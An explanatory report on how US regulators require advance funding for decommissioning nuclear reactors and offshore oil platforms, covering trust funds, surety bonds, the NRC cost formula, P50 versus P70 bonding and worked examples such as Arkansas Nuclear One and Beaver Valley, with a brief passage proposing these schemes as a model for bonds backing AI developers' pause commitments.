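# Financial assurance for decommissioning nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms, and its use as a model for an AI pause bond

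## Why operators must fund shutdown in advance

Decommissioning a facility means taking it out of service and cleaning it up or removing it, so that the operator's licence or lease obligations end. At a nuclear reactor, this mostly means dismantling radioactive equipment and disposing of it as waste. At an offshore oil platform, crews plug the wells and remove the structure. Regulators in the United States and several other countries require operators to arrange financial assurance in advance. This is money, or a binding promise of money from a financially sound party, that pays for the work if the operator does not.

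Operators must fund shutdown in advance mostly because a reactor or an oil field earns money for decades, but its largest clean-up bill arrives after the income has stopped. The bill is also big. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US reactors, gave a range of $280 million to $612 million per nuclear plant in *Financial Assurance for Decommissioning*, a page last updated in 2020. In a rule proposal in the Federal Register (2026), the Department of the Interior estimated that routine decommissioning of oil and gas facilities in US federal waters would cost roughly $35 billion to $41 billion in total.

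A bank can take a house if the borrower stops paying, but a regulator cannot recover clean-up costs by seizing a closed plant or platform. By then the reactor has no power to sell, the field has little oil, and anyone who takes over the property also takes over the clean-up bill. An operator that fully intends to pay can still go bankrupt in a year of low oil prices. The U.S. Department of the Interior counted more than 30 corporate bankruptcies among offshore oil and gas leaseholders since 2009.

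### The judgment-proof problem

Legal liability alone doesn't ensure that operators pay for clean-up, because they may owe more than they have. The classic account is Steven Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), which explains that a party treats any liability greater than its assets as if it were equal to them. In Shavell's example, someone with $30,000 regards a $100,000 judgment exactly as they would a $30,000 one. Similarly, a company with $40 million of assets and a $100 million obligation would bear only $40 million of it, and others would bear the remaining $60 million.

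Shavell's model concerns accidents. A company chooses how much to spend on care, x, and an accident then happens with probability p(x), which falls as care rises. If the accident would do harm h, the best level of care for society minimises

x + p(x)h,

the cost of care plus the expected harm. A company whose assets y are smaller than h can lose only y. If it is neutral towards risk, it minimises x + p(x)y and stops spending on care too early. Suppose the company with $40 million could cause a $100 million accident, and a precaution costing $600,000 would cut the chance of it by one percentage point. The precaution prevents $1 million of expected harm but saves the company only $400,000, so the company goes without.

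The cap on losses also distorts the decision to enter a business. Shavell gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets, which may build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses because the utility itself can lose no more than $100 million.

Unlike the bill for an accident, the bill for decommissioning is close to certain, which probably makes the incentive to prepare weaker. In the accident model, care still lowers the company's chance of losing its $40 million. Suppose instead that a $100 million clean-up is certain, and that $10 million of careful work during the operating years would reduce it to $70 million. Society would come out $20 million ahead, but the owners would get nothing back, because either bill would wipe out the company and they could have paid themselves the $10 million as a dividend. They have an incentive to prepare only if the bill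 is small enough for the company to have something left after paying it. Shavell did not model this case, but it follows from the same cap.

The company's assets may also be gone before the clean-up is due. Owners who expect a bill they cannot cover have a strong incentive to take money out beforehand, sell the facility to a buyer with even less, or dissolve the company. If the $40 million is gone by the time the work is due, the company pays none of the $100 million. Interior described a similar offshore pattern in the Federal Register, in which larger companies often transfer ageing "sunset" properties to smaller and less experienced ones. Such a sale can be sensible, since a small operator may run an old field more cheaply than a large one, but it leaves a weaker company as the first to face the clean-up. How far operators respond to these incentives is an empirical question that economists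 have since tested on oil and gas companies.

Shavell argues that many operators would choose not to buy insurance voluntarily. If a person with $30,000 bought full cover for a $100,000 liability, seven-tenths of the premium would pay for losses they would never have borne without insurance. A thinly funded operator has the same reason not to buy security for its clean-up, so regulators have to make the security compulsory.

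Shavell considered several remedies, including compulsory insurance, minimum asset requirements, direct safety regulation, criminal penalties, and extending liability to parties connected with the injurer. Decommissioning rules include measures similar to most of these. A required bond works somewhat like compulsory insurance, a test of the operator's financial strength resembles an asset requirement, and a parent company's guarantee adds the parent's assets. A trust fund goes further than an asset requirement because it takes the money out of the company's control, and a company that passes a financial test today could have no assets left in five years.

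An asset requirement also keeps out some parties whose activity would do more good than harm, as Shavell (2005) showed in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*. In that model, the best requirement is always lower than the full harm. Parties whose assets fall just short of the full harm already have nearly the right incentives, so excluding them prevents almost no bad decisions and gives up some worthwhile activity. The Interior Department made a looser version of this argument in 2026, when it proposed to cut the offshore industry's burden by about $6.2 billion to free capital for exploration and production.

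The result needs adjustment before it applies to decommissioning, because the harm Shavell considered may never happen, whereas every platform must eventually be removed. If a field cannot earn enough over its life to pay for removing its platform, society loses nothing when a funding rule prevents its development. A better objection is that, as Shavell noted, the gains from an activity may arrive only after it has begun, leaving a worthwhile entrant unable to pay beforehand. This is a fair argument for letting operators build up the money over the facility's working life, but if a plant closes early, its fund will be incomplete.

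### Who bears the loss under each instrument

A decommissioning trust fund is an account reserved for decommissioning and held by an outside trustee. The NRC regulation that governs reactor funds, *Reporting and recordkeeping for decommissioning planning*, requires the account to be separate from the licensee's assets and outside the administrative control of the licensee and its affiliates. The operator can fill the account before operations start, which the NRC calls prepayment, or pay into it periodically, which makes it an external sinking fund. The operator pays in advance, or its electricity customers do where the law lets a utility recover the cost through its rates. If the fund is too small, the operator owes the difference. If the operator has failed by then, the public may have to cover it.

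A surety bond is a bonding company's promise to pay or perform if the operator defaults. The North Carolina Department of Insurance's *Surety Bonds* gives the standard names for the parties: the principal owes the obligation (here, the operator), the obligee is protected by the bond (here, the regulator), and the surety guarantees the obligation. The surety pays up to the face amount of the bond and can then claim reimbursement from the operator. According to the finance-training company Wall Street Prep, bonds come with indemnity agreements in which the principal pledges assets to reimburse the surety. This makes a bond closer to credit than to ordinary insurance. The surety loses money mainly when the operator cannot repay it, which is also the situation the regulator is worried about.

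A letter of credit works similarly. A bank promises to pay when the beneficiary presents the documents the letter specifies. After paying, the bank seeks repayment from the operator and bears any loss it cannot recover.

With a third-party guarantee, another company, usually the operator's parent, promises to meet the obligation if the operator does not. Nobody sets any money aside, so the guarantor must pay from its general funds, and the guarantee is worth only what the guarantor can pay when the obligation comes due. A parent and its subsidiary sell into the same market and can fail in the same year. The NRC accepts a parent's guarantee only if the parent passes a financial test.

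Joint and several liability, a legal rule rather than a financial product, lets the regulator demand full performance from any one of several liable parties. Offshore, each current co-owner of a lease is liable for the whole clean-up. A former owner (a "predecessor") remains liable for obligations that arose before or during its ownership, but not for facilities that others built later. Whichever solvent party the regulator pursues bears the loss first and can try to recover money from the rest. If none of them is solvent, the facility is orphaned and the taxpayer is next to pay.

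### The two US regimes

The nuclear rules go back to a petition that the Public Interest Research Group and others filed in July 1977. The NRC responded in June 1988 with a final rule, NRC (1988), that set technical and financial criteria for decommissioning every licensed facility. The rule's stated aim was that licensees would have adequate funds available to do this.

The NRC revised its decommissioning funding rules in 1998 because it expected the deregulation of electricity generation, according to *Summary of Staff Biennial Review and Findings* (Kock, 2026), an NRC staff paper. A utility with regulated rates can charge its customers for decommissioning, but a plant that sells at market prices has no such assured income. The amendment gave licensees more ways to provide assurance and required them to report on their funds every two years. In 2011 the NRC amended the rules again to make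 "legacy sites" less likely. These are facilities with complex problems whose owners cannot finish decommissioning for technical or financial reasons.

NRC rules define decommissioning as removing a facility safely from service and reducing its radioactivity until the NRC can end the licence and release the site, with or without restrictions on its use. The definition excludes demolishing uncontaminated buildings, such as an office block. Kock reported that the decommissioning trust funds of 94 operating reactors held about $84 billion at the end of 2024, or roughly $890 million per reactor, and those of 23 reactors in decommissioning held another $11.5 billion. NRC staff found no shortfalls at the operating reactors in that review.

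The offshore rules are based on the Outer Continental Shelf Lands Act, the 1953 statute under which the federal government leases the seabed beyond state waters. The Act authorises the Secretary of the Interior to issue regulations and makes compliance with them a condition of obtaining, keeping or transferring a lease. The present bonding system dates from May 1997, according to the Federal Register. Leaseholders post a base bond in an amount set by regulation, and the regulator can demand supplemental financial assurance, depending largely on the leaseholder's financial health.

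Most of the protection in the nuclear system comes from money the operator no longer controls. Offshore regulators excuse companies that look financially strong from posting more than the base amount, and rely on co-owners and former owners to pay if a company turns out to be weaker than it looked.

How financially strong a company must look is still in dispute. Interior tightened the tests in April 2024 with a rule that it expected to require $6.9 billion in new security. Industry associations and several states sued, and in March 2026 Interior proposed loosening the rule before it had begun collecting the security.

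Until the summer of 2026, two Interior bureaus shared this work. The Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (BOEM) ran the leasing and decided how much security to demand. The Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE) estimated the clean-up costs and made companies do the clean-up. Both came from the Minerals Management Service, which Interior created in 1982. Interior broke it up after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of April 2010, partly because of conflicts of interest between staff who regulated drilling and staff who collected the revenue from it.

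On July 10, 2026, the Secretary of the Interior merged the two bureaus into the Marine Minerals Administration. The department's order, *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, keeps existing regulations in force and lets the old bureaus' directors and staff keep the operating authority they need until the new agency's director notifies them of a change. Royalty collection stays in a separate office.

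Stevenson (2026), in *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*, reported that Democrats and environmentalists criticized the merger as a reversal of key reforms made after Deepwater Horizon. The Department of the Interior maintains that companies' operational failures, rather than the old agency's structure, were the main cause of the disaster, and that splitting the agency duplicated management. For financial assurance, the change may matter less than the dispute suggests, because BOEM already had the awkward task of both promoting leases and deciding how much security leaseholders must post. The merged agency now also produces the cost estimates and enforces clean-up.

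People who design AI pause commitments have reason to study these schemes, because in both cases a company promises a costly act years ahead and may be unwilling or unable to perform it when it is due. A pause commitment is a developer's promise to stop training or deploying AI models when a stated condition is met, and an AI pause bond would be assets or a guarantee that the developer loses if it breaks the promise. A platform owner typically defaults because it has run out of money, but an AI developer might be at its richest when its pause condition is met, and would more likely default to protect its revenue and its lead over competitors.

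## How the required amount is calculated

US regulators calculate the required amount differently for reactors and offshore facilities. For reactors, the NRC uses a single formula from the 1980s to set a minimum for each plant. Offshore, BSEE estimates the cost of decommissioning each facility from what companies have spent on similar work, and BOEM decides how cautious an estimate to use when it demands security.

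### The NRC's minimum formula

The formula starts from a base sum in January 1986 dollars, which depends on the type of reactor and on its thermal power, P (the heat the core produces, in megawatts). US power reactors come in two types. In a pressurized-water reactor, the water that passes through the core stays in a closed loop and heats a separate supply of water to make steam. In a boiling-water reactor, steam from the core drives the turbine directly, which contaminates the turbine and leaves more radioactive equipment to remove. The NRC regulation sets these base sums, in millions of dollars:

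| Thermal power | Pressurized-water | Boiling-water |
|---|---|---|
| 3,400 MW or more | 105 | 135 |
| 1,200 to 3,400 MW | 75 + 0.0088P | 104 + 0.009P |
| Less than 1,200 MW | 85.6 (as for 1,200 MW) | 114.8 (as for 1,200 MW) |

A reactor's power has little effect on the base sum. Doubling a pressurized-water reactor's power from 1,200 to 2,400 megawatts raises the sum by only 12 percent, and a very small reactor has the same base sum as a 1,200-megawatt one.

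The operator then multiplies the base sum by a factor of at least

0.65L + 0.13E + 0.22B,

where L, E and B are current labour, energy and waste-burial costs as multiples of their January 1986 levels. Operators must repeat this adjustment every year. They may provide more than the result, but not less.

The values of B come from the NRC publication NUREG-1307. Its latest edition, *Report on Waste Burial Charges* (Short and Toyooka, 2025), traces the formula to the estimated cost of decommissioning two reference plants, one pressurized-water and one boiling-water. The 2024 draft, also by Short and Toyooka, gives the details. The underlying studies date from the late 1970s and early 1980s, and analysts later restated their estimates in 1986 dollars. The total for the pressurized-water plant was $103.5 million, including a 25 percent contingency. Labour, materials and services made up 64 percent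 of it, energy and waste transport 14 percent, and burial 22 percent. The shares for the boiling-water plant were similar, at 66, 12 and 22 percent, so the NRC averaged the two sets and used the same weights for both types.

L comes from a regional index of employment costs. E combines the prices of industrial electricity and fuel oil. To find B, analysts take the reference plant's list of radioactive waste, such as steam generators, pipes and contaminated concrete, calculate what burying it would cost at today's charges, and divide by the 1986 cost. The prices are therefore up to date, but the quantities of waste still come from the original studies.

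### The minimum for Arkansas Nuclear One

Arkansas Nuclear One, Unit 1 is a pressurized-water reactor run by the utility company Entergy. Its thermal power is 2,568 megawatts, according to an Entergy filing by Halter (2019), in *Decommissioning Funding Status Report*. The base sum is therefore

75 + (0.0088 × 2,568) = $97.6 million.

The 2024 factors in Short and Toyooka's draft, for a pressurized-water reactor in the South with no disposal site reserved for its group of states, are:

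| Component | Weight | Cost relative to 1986 | Weight × cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour, materials and services (L) | 0.65 | 3.20 | 2.08 |
| Energy and waste transport (E) | 0.13 | 3.37 | 0.44 |
| Waste burial (B) | 0.22 | 12.41 | 2.73 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 5.25 |

Multiplying $97.6 million by 5.25 gives about $512 million. *Arkansas Nuclear One, Units 1 and 2* (McLatchie, 2025), a report for the NRC, lists Entergy's figure for the end of 2024 as $510.8 million. The difference is probably because Entergy used price indexes from later in the year.

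The NRC's *2025 Decommissioning Funding Status Report* lists $530.2 million for Unit 1, which looks like a mistake. The same table lists $531.8 million for Unit 2, a larger reactor on the same site. Under the formula, Unit 1's amount should be about 4 percent lower, or roughly $511 million.

Burial made up 22 percent of the cost in 1986 but accounts for 52 percent of the current minimum at Unit 1. Burial charges have risen to about 12 times their 1986 level, while labour costs have risen to only about three times theirs. The minimum therefore depends heavily on where the owner expects to send the waste. The NRC table lists a minimum of $416 million for each of the two Comanche Peak reactors in Texas, which can use a disposal site in their own state. The minimum is $549 million for each of the Vogtle reactors in Georgia, which have the same base sum and labour region but no in-state disposal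 site.

The required amount depends partly on which disposal site the owner assumes will take the plant's waste. For a large pressurized-water reactor in South Carolina, the minimum would be about $1.17 billion if all the waste went to the site in that state, and about $560 million if most of it went to a cheaper site in Utah. Short and Toyooka leave the choice to the owner, and their draft indicates that no owner of a pressurized-water reactor used the more expensive assumption in 2023. Assuming the cheaper site is reasonable if it will still be open and cheap when the plant closes, which may be decades away.

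The minimum can also fall. When the NRC issued the latest factors, it expected minimums to be lower on average than in 2023 because two disposal sites had cut their charges, according to the notice *NRC's Report on Waste Burial Charges* (2025). The minimum for Arkansas Unit 1 rose by about 8 percent over six years, from the $472.4 million that Halter calculated for 2018. Labour and energy costs raised it, while the burial factor fell from 12.85 to 12.41.

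### What the formula leaves out

The NRC counts only radiological work as decommissioning, so the formula leaves out the cost of demolishing uncontaminated buildings. It also leaves out the cost of managing spent fuel, which the owner must keep safe after shutdown until someone else takes it. The facility that stores the fuel needs its own clean-up money too, and Halter listed $7.36 million for this separately from the minimum for Arkansas Unit 1.

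The calculation also leaves out some radioactive waste. Short and Toyooka assume that owners dispose of waste from day-to-day operation as they go, using operating budgets. Plants without easy access to a disposal site may store the waste instead, and some of it may remain when the plant closes. The draft warns that the volume could be significant at plants that run for more than 40 years. Old equipment can build up in the same way. In 2024, Entergy was still storing four steam generators that it had removed at Arkansas Nuclear One in 2000 and 2005. It sought permission that year to spend up to $20 million per unit from the trust funds to dispose of them and an old reactor vessel head.

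The formula gives only a rough figure, even for the work it covers. Kock told the NRC's commissioners that the certified amounts do not represent the actual cost of decommissioning, but assure that licensees have "the bulk of the funds". It isn't clear how much counts as the bulk, and either 60 or 95 percent of the eventual cost could arguably qualify.

Kock considers site-specific estimates, which start from the actual plant, more accurate than the formula. An owner may base its certification on one if the total is at least the formula amount, but few do so while the plant is operating. Short and Toyooka counted four site-specific estimates among 93 operating reactors in 2023, and the NRC again counted four in its 2025 review.

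The estimates in the NRC table are much higher than the formula amounts for comparable reactors. Beaver Valley Unit 1 in Pennsylvania has a site-specific estimate of $921 million. Unit 2, a similar reactor next to it, has a formula minimum of $550 million. The two reactors at Diablo Canyon in California have estimates of $1.38 billion and $1.29 billion, while large pressurized-water reactors at Palo Verde in Arizona have formula minimums of $570 million.

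These cases show that the formula amount can be less than half of an owner's own estimate, but they are a poor guide to the typical gap. Owners could not have used a site-specific estimate lower than the formula amount, so the table contains none. The table also doesn't break the estimates down by type of work, and some of the difference may arise because they cover more work than the formula does. Owners can also have a financial reason to submit a higher estimate. If the estimate includes a defined period of safe storage, in which the closed plant stands for years before dismantling, the NRC lets the owner count investment growth during that period as well.

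About five years before a reactor's expected closure, the NRC requires every owner to prepare a preliminary cost estimate based on the main factors affecting the cost of decommissioning, rather than rely only on the formula. If the estimate is well above the formula amount, the owner has about five years of electricity sales left to make up the difference, after saving towards a lower target for several decades. If the reactor closes early, as in the cases discussed in the previous section, the owner may not have even those five years.

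Future revisions could reduce the minimum further. Short and Toyooka noted in their draft that some very low-activity waste could go to cheaper sites than the four licensed ones, and that the NRC planned to study this option for the next edition. If owners use such sites, the present burial factor overstates one part of the cost, which would offset some of the omissions.

### How BSEE estimates offshore costs

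Until 2020, BSEE used an algorithm to produce one decommissioning cost estimate for each facility in the Gulf. It now uses the decommissioning costs that companies must report, and publishes three estimates for each facility, called P50, P70 and P90. The number is the percentage chance that the estimate will cover the full cost. If a platform has a P70 estimate of $12 million, there is a 70 percent chance that the work will cost $12 million or less. Interior clarified in the Federal Register that a P70 estimate is not 70 percent of the expected cost.

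The offshore method has two advantages over the nuclear one. It uses the actual costs of past work, and it gives the regulator the probability that a given sum will be too small. The NRC formula includes a contingency but doesn't give the probability that the total will be enough.

A made-up platform shows what each level leaves uncovered. Suppose its clean-up has ten equally likely costs: $6, $7, $8, $9, $10, $11, $12, $15, $20 and $32 million. Most of the outcomes are close together, but a damaged well or a toppled structure could make the work far more expensive. The average cost is $13 million. If the operator defaults and nobody else pays, a bond at each level would leave the following shortfalls:

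| Level | Bond | Chance that the bond is too small | Average shortfall across all ten outcomes | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P50 | $10 million | 50% | $4.0 million | $22 million |
| P70 | $12 million | 30% | $3.1 million | $20 million |
| P90 | $20 million | 10% | $1.2 million | $12 million |

A P50 bond is by definition too small in half of cases, but the size of the shortfall depends on how expensive those cases are. In this example, the one $32 million outcome causes more than half of the average shortfall under a P50 bond. A P70 bond is $2 million larger but cuts the average shortfall by less than a quarter, because it barely reduces the shortfall in the worst case.

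Money left over from cheap jobs doesn't cover the shortfall on expensive ones. If a P50 bond is $10 million and the work costs $6 million, the regulator normally has no claim to the remaining $4 million and cannot spend it on a different platform. If the work costs $32 million, somebody has to pay the $22 million that the bond doesn't cover.

Interior estimates that all routine offshore decommissioning will cost between $35 billion (the P50 total) and $41 billion (the P70 total). If Interior added up the estimates for individual facilities to get these totals, their chances of being enough are not 50 and 70 percent. For a hundred platforms like the one above, the P50 estimates would add up to $1 billion and the P70 estimates to $1.2 billion, but the expected cost would be $1.3 billion. When a few jobs can turn out very expensive, the sum of the P50 estimates is too low for the group. Real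 costs may be less lopsided than in this example, which would make the gap smaller.

### The dispute over P70 and P50

The 2024 offshore rule required BOEM to base supplemental financial assurance on P70 decommissioning cost estimates. In March 2026, Interior proposed using P50 instead and loosening the tests that determine which companies must post security.

Interior gave two main reasons for using P50. Many commenters on an earlier proposal, mostly small independent operators, had said that P50 was closest to their internal estimates of decommissioning costs. Interior also argued that smaller bonds would free up capital, which would earn companies more income and make them less likely to go bankrupt.

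The US Small Business Administration's Office of Advocacy, which represents small firms in federal rulemaking, supported the change. Its *Advocacy Supports BOEM's Proposed Revisions to Offshore Financial Assurance Requirements* (2026) described the new cost estimate as more balanced and cited BOEM's estimate that the whole proposal would cut small businesses' obligations by more than $6 billion and save them $498 million a year in premiums. Most of the effect may come from the looser tests rather than from P50. The figures imply an annual premium of about 8 percent of the amount secured, which is a heavy cost for a small company. But sureties would probably not charge so much unless they saw a serious risk of default, and without the bonds, former owners or the public would bear that risk.

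The operators may well be right that their evidence supports P50 as a central estimate. A company planning its budget wants a figure that is about as likely to be too high as too low. A bond has a different purpose, because the regulator draws on it only after the operator has failed to do the work, and whoever is next in line must then cover any cost above the bond. The case for P70 is that the company that earned the income from the field should carry more of this risk than the taxpayer. In February 2024, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had also recommended that Interior require higher levels of supplemental bonding.

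Interior pointed out that the choice of P50 or P70 affects only the size of the bond, and that the company still owes the full cost of the work. But a bankrupt company is unlikely to be able to pay it all. A solvent former owner could still pay, but under the same proposal BOEM would generally demand no supplemental security for work that a financially strong former owner is liable for. The P50 bonds would therefore be concentrated on leases where neither the current owners nor any former owner looks financially strong, and where the public is most likely to pay if the bond runs out.

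The bankruptcy argument is harder to assess. A company that spends the freed capital on a productive well may become less likely to go bankrupt, but it could also drill a dry well or pay the money to its shareholders. Companies with the weakest finances have the least reason to keep the money for clean-up, for the reasons Shavell gave.

P50 and P70 may also be inaccurate for the facilities that matter most. BSEE builds the estimates from reported spending, much of which presumably comes from companies that were solvent enough to finish decommissioning. An insolvent operator may have neglected its wells and platforms for years, and the government might pay more to decommission them than a solvent company would have. If so, a P50 bond would be too small in more than half of the cases where the government has to use it.

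## Nuclear decommissioning trusts: paying in, investing and withdrawing

After calculating the minimum for its reactor, an owner must show the NRC how it will have the money by the time the reactor closes. Nearly all owners use a trust fund, as NRC (2001) noted in a rule proposal. They pay into it either in full before the reactor starts running or in instalments.

### Paying in

Under the NRC's *§ 50.75 Reporting and recordkeeping for decommissioning planning*, an owner may fund decommissioning entirely by instalments only if its customers have to supply the money. This covers utilities that recover the whole cost through regulated rates and owners that receive a "non-bypassable charge", which customers pay whichever company sells them electricity. An owner that sells power at market prices must already hold enough, after allowing for some future growth in the fund, or make up the difference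 in another way, such as a guarantee.

The payments are small for each customer. World Nuclear News' *Funding for decommissioning under review* (2009) put them at 0.1 to 0.2 cents per kilowatt-hour. At those rates, payments for a 1,000-megawatt reactor running 90 percent of the time would total about $8 million to $16 million a year.

In its guidance, the NRC suggests that an owner divide the shortfall by the years left on the licence, so an owner that needs another $300 million over 20 years would pay in $15 million a year. But NRC staff have never held owners strictly to this, according to the NRC's *2009 Summary of Decommissioning Funding Status Reports for Nuclear Power Reactors* (2009). They leave the timing mostly to the state and federal agencies that regulate electricity rates, although the NRC can change an owner's schedule if it thinks the fund is growing too slowly.

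Owners can also count future investment growth of up to 2 percent a year above inflation. If the work will cost C in today's money and the reactor has n years left, the fund needs

C / 1.02^n

today. A $500 million job that is 20 years away requires $336 million now, and one that is 40 years away requires $226 million. An owner that uses the formula amount can count this growth until the reactor closes, plus a reduced amount for the first seven years of dismantling. An owner with a site-specific estimate that includes a period of safe storage can count it until the work ends. That can be 60 years after closure, and growth of 2 percent a year more than triples the money over 60 years. A rate regulator can also authorise a higher growth rate.

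A fund can therefore be nearly empty and still satisfy the NRC. The NRC's *2025 Decommissioning Funding Status Report for Operating Power Reactor Licensees* lists $38.6 million in the fund for Vogtle Unit 3 in Georgia at the end of 2024 and projects a balance of $996 million when the reactor closes in 2062. At 2 percent annual growth, the 2024 balance would reach only about $81 million by then. Nearly all the rest has to come from future payments, or from faster growth if the rate regulator has authorised it.

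### Who invests the money

State rate regulators used to oversee the terms of most trusts. The NRC expected deregulation to weaken that oversight, so it set its own rules (NRC 2002). The trustee must be a government agency or an institution that a government agency regulates and examines. The trust's terms must require the trustee to give the NRC 30 working days' notice before paying out money for most purposes other than decommissioning or routine administration, and to withhold the payment if the NRC objects.

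The NRC adds investment limits for owners that are not electric utilities. Their trusts may not buy securities issued by the owner or by any other company that owns or operates a reactor, and may hold no more than 10 percent of their assets in such companies indirectly, for example through an index fund. These limits matter because an accident or a change in the power market could close several reactors early and make their owners' shares fall at the same time. The owner may not manage the fund from day to day or pick individual investments, and the fund's manager must act as a prudent investor would. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates wholesale electricity rates, has a similar rule for utilities. They may give the trustee a written investment policy but may not choose individual investments, according to the eCFR, the government's online collection of federal regulations.

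It is less clear how well the NRC has enforced its limits. The Government Accountability Office's *Nuclear Regulation* (Rusco, 2012) reported that the NRC had never reviewed whether owners complied with them. The NRC agreed to consider checking a sample.

None of these limits caps how much of a fund is in shares. At the end of 2024, the tax-favoured trusts that hold most of the money had an average of 59 percent in shares, according to NISA Investment Advisors' *Nuclear Decommissioning Trust Survey* (2024). About 15 years earlier, company pension funds often had a similar mix, but they have since moved much of their money into long-term bonds that better match what they owe. No owner in the survey reported using such bonds for decommissioning.

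The trusts have earned good returns from shares so far. NISA Investment Advisors calculated an average return of 6.9 percent a year after tax over 31 years, while estimates of decommissioning costs rose by about 2.8 percent a year between 1996 and 2024. On those figures, the funds outgrew costs by roughly 4 percentage points a year, about twice the 2 percent that the NRC lets owners assume. That limit is reasonably cautious over a long period, but it offers less protection to a reactor that closes just after a market crash.

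### Reports and the time allowed to fix a shortfall

Every owner reports to the NRC by March 31 of every second year. The report lists the fund's balance, the amount required, the payments still to come and the assumed growth rates. Owners report annually in the last five years before closure, during a merger, or when a reactor closes early.

If a report shows a shortfall, the owner must correct it by the time the next report is due, according to Kock. The owner can add money, provide a parent company's guarantee or wait for the investments to recover. The deadline may be less firm than Kock suggests, because another NRC staff paper attributes it to a regulatory guide rather than to the regulation.

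NRC staff treat a shortfall that appears between two reports as a temporary lapse. If a fund fell short in January 2025, the owner might first report it in March 2027 and have until March 2029 to fix it. In 2009, a petitioner asked the NRC to require annual reports from all reactor owners and extra deposits within 90 days of a shortfall. The NRC denied the petition (NRC, 2011).

### Taking money out

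The NRC releases the money in stages, which are set out in the eCFR's *§ 50.82 Termination of license*. The percentages apply to the formula amount, not to the fund's balance. For Arkansas Nuclear One, Unit 1, whose owner put the formula amount at $510.8 million, they work out as follows:

| Purpose | What the owner must do first | Limit | Arkansas Unit 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning, including while the reactor runs | Nothing further | 3% of the formula amount | $15 million |
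| Starting the work | Certify that the reactor has closed and the fuel is out, submit a decommissioning report and wait 90 days | Another 20% | $102 million |
| The rest of the work | Submit a site-specific cost estimate | The rest of the fund, if the withdrawals pass three tests | |

The 20 percent limit may not restrict many owners. The decommissioning report is due within two years of closure and must include a site-specific cost estimate, so an owner that files a complete report has already met the NRC's requirement for larger withdrawals.

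The three tests apply to withdrawals at every stage. The money must pay for legitimate decommissioning work. The withdrawal must leave enough to put the reactor into safe storage and keep it there if something unexpected happens. It also must not hinder the owner's ability to make up any shortfall in the fund. Once decommissioning withdrawals have begun, the owner generally doesn't have to notify the NRC before each one.

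The owner reports every year on what it has spent, what is left in the fund and what the remaining work will cost. If the balance, assumed growth of 2 percent a year after inflation and any other security don't cover that cost, the owner must provide additional security in the same report. It normally has 60 years from closure to finish decommissioning.

### Testing the "no shortfall" finding at Beaver Valley

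All 23 reactors in decommissioning passed the review that Kock reported in February 2026, some because their owners provided extra financial security. The finding of no shortfall at the 94 operating reactors means that their owners are on course to cover decommissioning under the NRC's assumptions, though some funds may still hold less than the full cost when their reactors close.

The NRC projects that the funds for two of the 94 reactors will hold less than the required amount at closure. The gap at Perry in Ohio is only $45 million, and the NRC calculated it for closure in March 2026, before the plant's licence was renewed to 2046. The fund for Beaver Valley Unit 1 in Pennsylvania had $360 million at the end of 2024. The NRC projects that it will have $415 million at closure in January 2036, well below the site-specific estimate of $921 million.

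The owner can close a gap of this size by waiting. An earlier operator laid out the plan year by year in FENOC's *Supplemental Information Regarding Decommissioning Funding Status Report for Beaver Valley Power Station* (2017). At that time the fund had $287 million and the estimate was $712 million, both in 2016 dollars. The plan assumed no further deposits and 2 percent real growth:

| Period | Withdrawals | Balance at the end |
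|---|---|---|
| 2017 to 2035 | None | $418 million |
| 2036 to 2037, preparing for storage | $107 million | $325 million |
| 2038 to 2088, mostly storage | $188 million | $565 million |
| 2089 to 2095, main dismantling | $415 million | $192 million |
| 2096 to 2097 | $2 million | $197 million |

The most expensive work comes more than 50 years after closure, so it needs little money at the start. The plan has the owner withdraw $116 million in 2091, for example, but $39 million in 2036 would grow into that sum. If the owner withdraws W_t in year t after closure, the fund needs

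the sum of W_t / 1.02^t

when the reactor closes. For FENOC's schedule this comes to about $360 million, or roughly half of the $712 million total.

The newer figures leave a smaller margin. If the $921 million is spent on the 2017 plan's schedule, the fund would need about $465 million at closure, $50 million more than the NRC projects. Even if the fund grew by the full 2 percent a year until 2036, it would reach about $448 million, which is slightly too little. The NRC may still be right, because the owner may now plan to spend the money later or in different proportions. A real return of 2.4 percent after closure would also be enough. But an owner that dismantled the plant immediately after closure, over 5 or 10 years, would be short by several hundred million dollars.

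The plan also depends on costs rising no faster than general inflation, and the record so far isn't encouraging. The site-specific estimate rose to $777 million in 2020 and $873 million in 2022, according to the NRC's *2021 Decommissioning Funding Status Report for Operating Power Reactor Licensees* and its 2023 edition, and later reached $921 million. Under FENOC's plan, the fund would have covered 47 percent of the estimated cost by the end of 2024. It actually covered 39 percent, slightly less than the 40 percent it started with, despite a strong stock market for much of that time.

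Some company also has to look after the closed plant for half a century. Beaver Valley's owner had announced that it would retire both reactors early. It reversed the decision in March 2020, weeks after leaving bankruptcy under a new name, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Wrap Up* (2020).

A longer operating life would help a great deal. Vistra, the present owner, plans to seek a 20-year licence extension. Growth of 2 percent a year over that time would turn $415 million into about $617 million, and the main dismantling would also happen later. The NRC doesn't let owners count on an extension in advance. *Decommissioning Funding Assurance* (2009) states that the agency's analysis disregards expected licence renewals and "unsupported hopes for better market performance".

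Beaver Valley Unit 1 stands out partly because its owner submitted a site-specific estimate. Unit 2's fund is projected to reach $755 million, well above the formula amount of $550 million. But if dismantling Unit 2 costs about as much as dismantling Unit 1, its fund will also be too small to pay for the work immediately after closure.

Rusco compared the formula with site-specific estimates for 12 reactors. The formula amount was 57 to 76 percent of the estimate at five reactors and 84 to 103 percent at the other seven. He recommended that the NRC define what it means by "the bulk" of the cost. The NRC replied that its regulatory system as a whole was comprehensive enough to make a definition unnecessary. That is reasonable as long as owners can still pay when closure approaches, because they must then produce better estimates and make up any shortfall in the fund.

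### What happened after the 2008 crash

The 2008 crash showed how quickly the funds can fall behind. Between the end of 2006 and the end of 2008, their total value fell from $35.8 billion to $31.3 billion, according to the NRC. Costs rose at the same time, so the funds fell from 84 to 67 percent of the required minimum. NRC staff found that 27 of 104 reactors were short, by a total of more than $2.4 billion. Normally, four or five would be short, according to an NRC memo obtained by the Associated Press and reported in the Washington Examiner's *NRC to send shortfall letters to 30 atomic plants* (2009).

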